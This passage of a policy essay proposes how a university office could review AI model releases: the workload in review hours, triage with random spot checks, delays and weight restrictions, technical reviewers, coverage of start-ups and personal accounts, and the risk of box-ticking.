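The 640-hour figure comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which describes how six people each spent about a day a week for three months checking a single argument about the safety of an AI system. That is about four months of full-time work for one person. Few university systems would need such close study, but a 40-hour review of a very dangerous one might be superficial.

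The total hours depend mostly on how many releases get a full review. Each additional 1% of releases adds 160 hours if they get a full review, compared with 12 hours for a short one. An office that sends every slightly worrying release to the full panel will soon be overwhelmed.

Triage can also let a dangerous system through. To estimate how often this happens, the office could give a short review to a random 5% of the 356 releases it only registered. That would add 18 reviews, or 54 hours of work.

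These figures exclude the researchers' time. If the form takes half an hour, testing for a short review takes 20 hours and testing for a full review takes 100 hours, researchers would spend 1,400 hours a year, far more than the reviewers would. A careful team would do much of this testing anyway, but some teams would be doing it for the first time.

### Delay and openness

Review would delay about nine releases in ten by a few hours at most, which should ease any worry researchers may have about missing their chance to be first. The others would need a full review, which should take a month. Their teams could send in the form when they submit their papers, since a conference can take four months to decide. If the office misses its deadline for a short review, the team should be allowed to open the demo with a login and a low daily limit. It should still have to wait for the review before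 releasing weights, because they are hard to recall.

The harm to open science is more serious. Kaffee and colleagues note that limiting access can also hinder legitimate users. Under the NeurIPS code, researchers who release a model should provide what outsiders need to examine and audit it. A panel that restricts a model's weights should therefore set a date to review the restriction and let other researchers apply for access.

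### Reviewers who don't understand the system

At least one reviewer of every demo should be technical, because a philosopher or lawyer may not know which tests a model needs, and a team could easily impress them with a high score on an irrelevant one. Smaller universities could share reviewers, which would also reduce the awkwardness of judging close colleagues. Reviewers should try the system themselves and choose some of the test questions. This takes no programming skill, but some answers need an expert to judge them, such as a pharmacist when a chatbot is asked about blood thinners.

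*EthicAlly* (2025) describes a prototype AI tool that helps social scientists notice ethical problems before they apply for review. A similar tool could point out missing answers on a release form, but a person should still choose the tier, because teams would quickly learn which phrases the software accepted.

### Personal accounts and start-ups

The rule should depend on whose resources went into the work, because a student can upload a model from a personal account and a professor can move a project to a start-up. A team that used the university's computers, data, funding or paid time should fill in the form. When a start-up licenses a system from the university, the technology transfer office can write the review's conditions into the licence.

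Some people will still avoid the review, and a university has no authority over a graduate who builds something at home. It also cannot threaten a penalty as severe as five years without federal funding. But it can refuse to host or publicise unreviewed systems, and it can offer reviewed teams free hosting, legal help and someone to answer complaints as an incentive. A student who wants to put a demo online by Friday may well accept that offer. It would have less effect on researchers who expect to be refused approval, as the Zurich team apparently did.

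### Box-ticking

Forms tend to produce standard answers. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* cites an analysis that found the impact statements NeurIPS required in 2020 were uneven in quality at best. Bernstein and colleagues warn that review driven by regulation can become "ethical window dressing".

A list of a chatbot's ten worst answers is harder to fake than a statement like "we take safety seriously," because the team has to look for bad answers to make the list. The office should also publish each year how many releases it changed, how many demos it withdrew, and how many systems caused trouble after it had only registered them. If two years of short reviews have changed almost nothing and the random checks have found nothing, the university should drop the short reviews and spend those hours on the few systems that could do serious harm.
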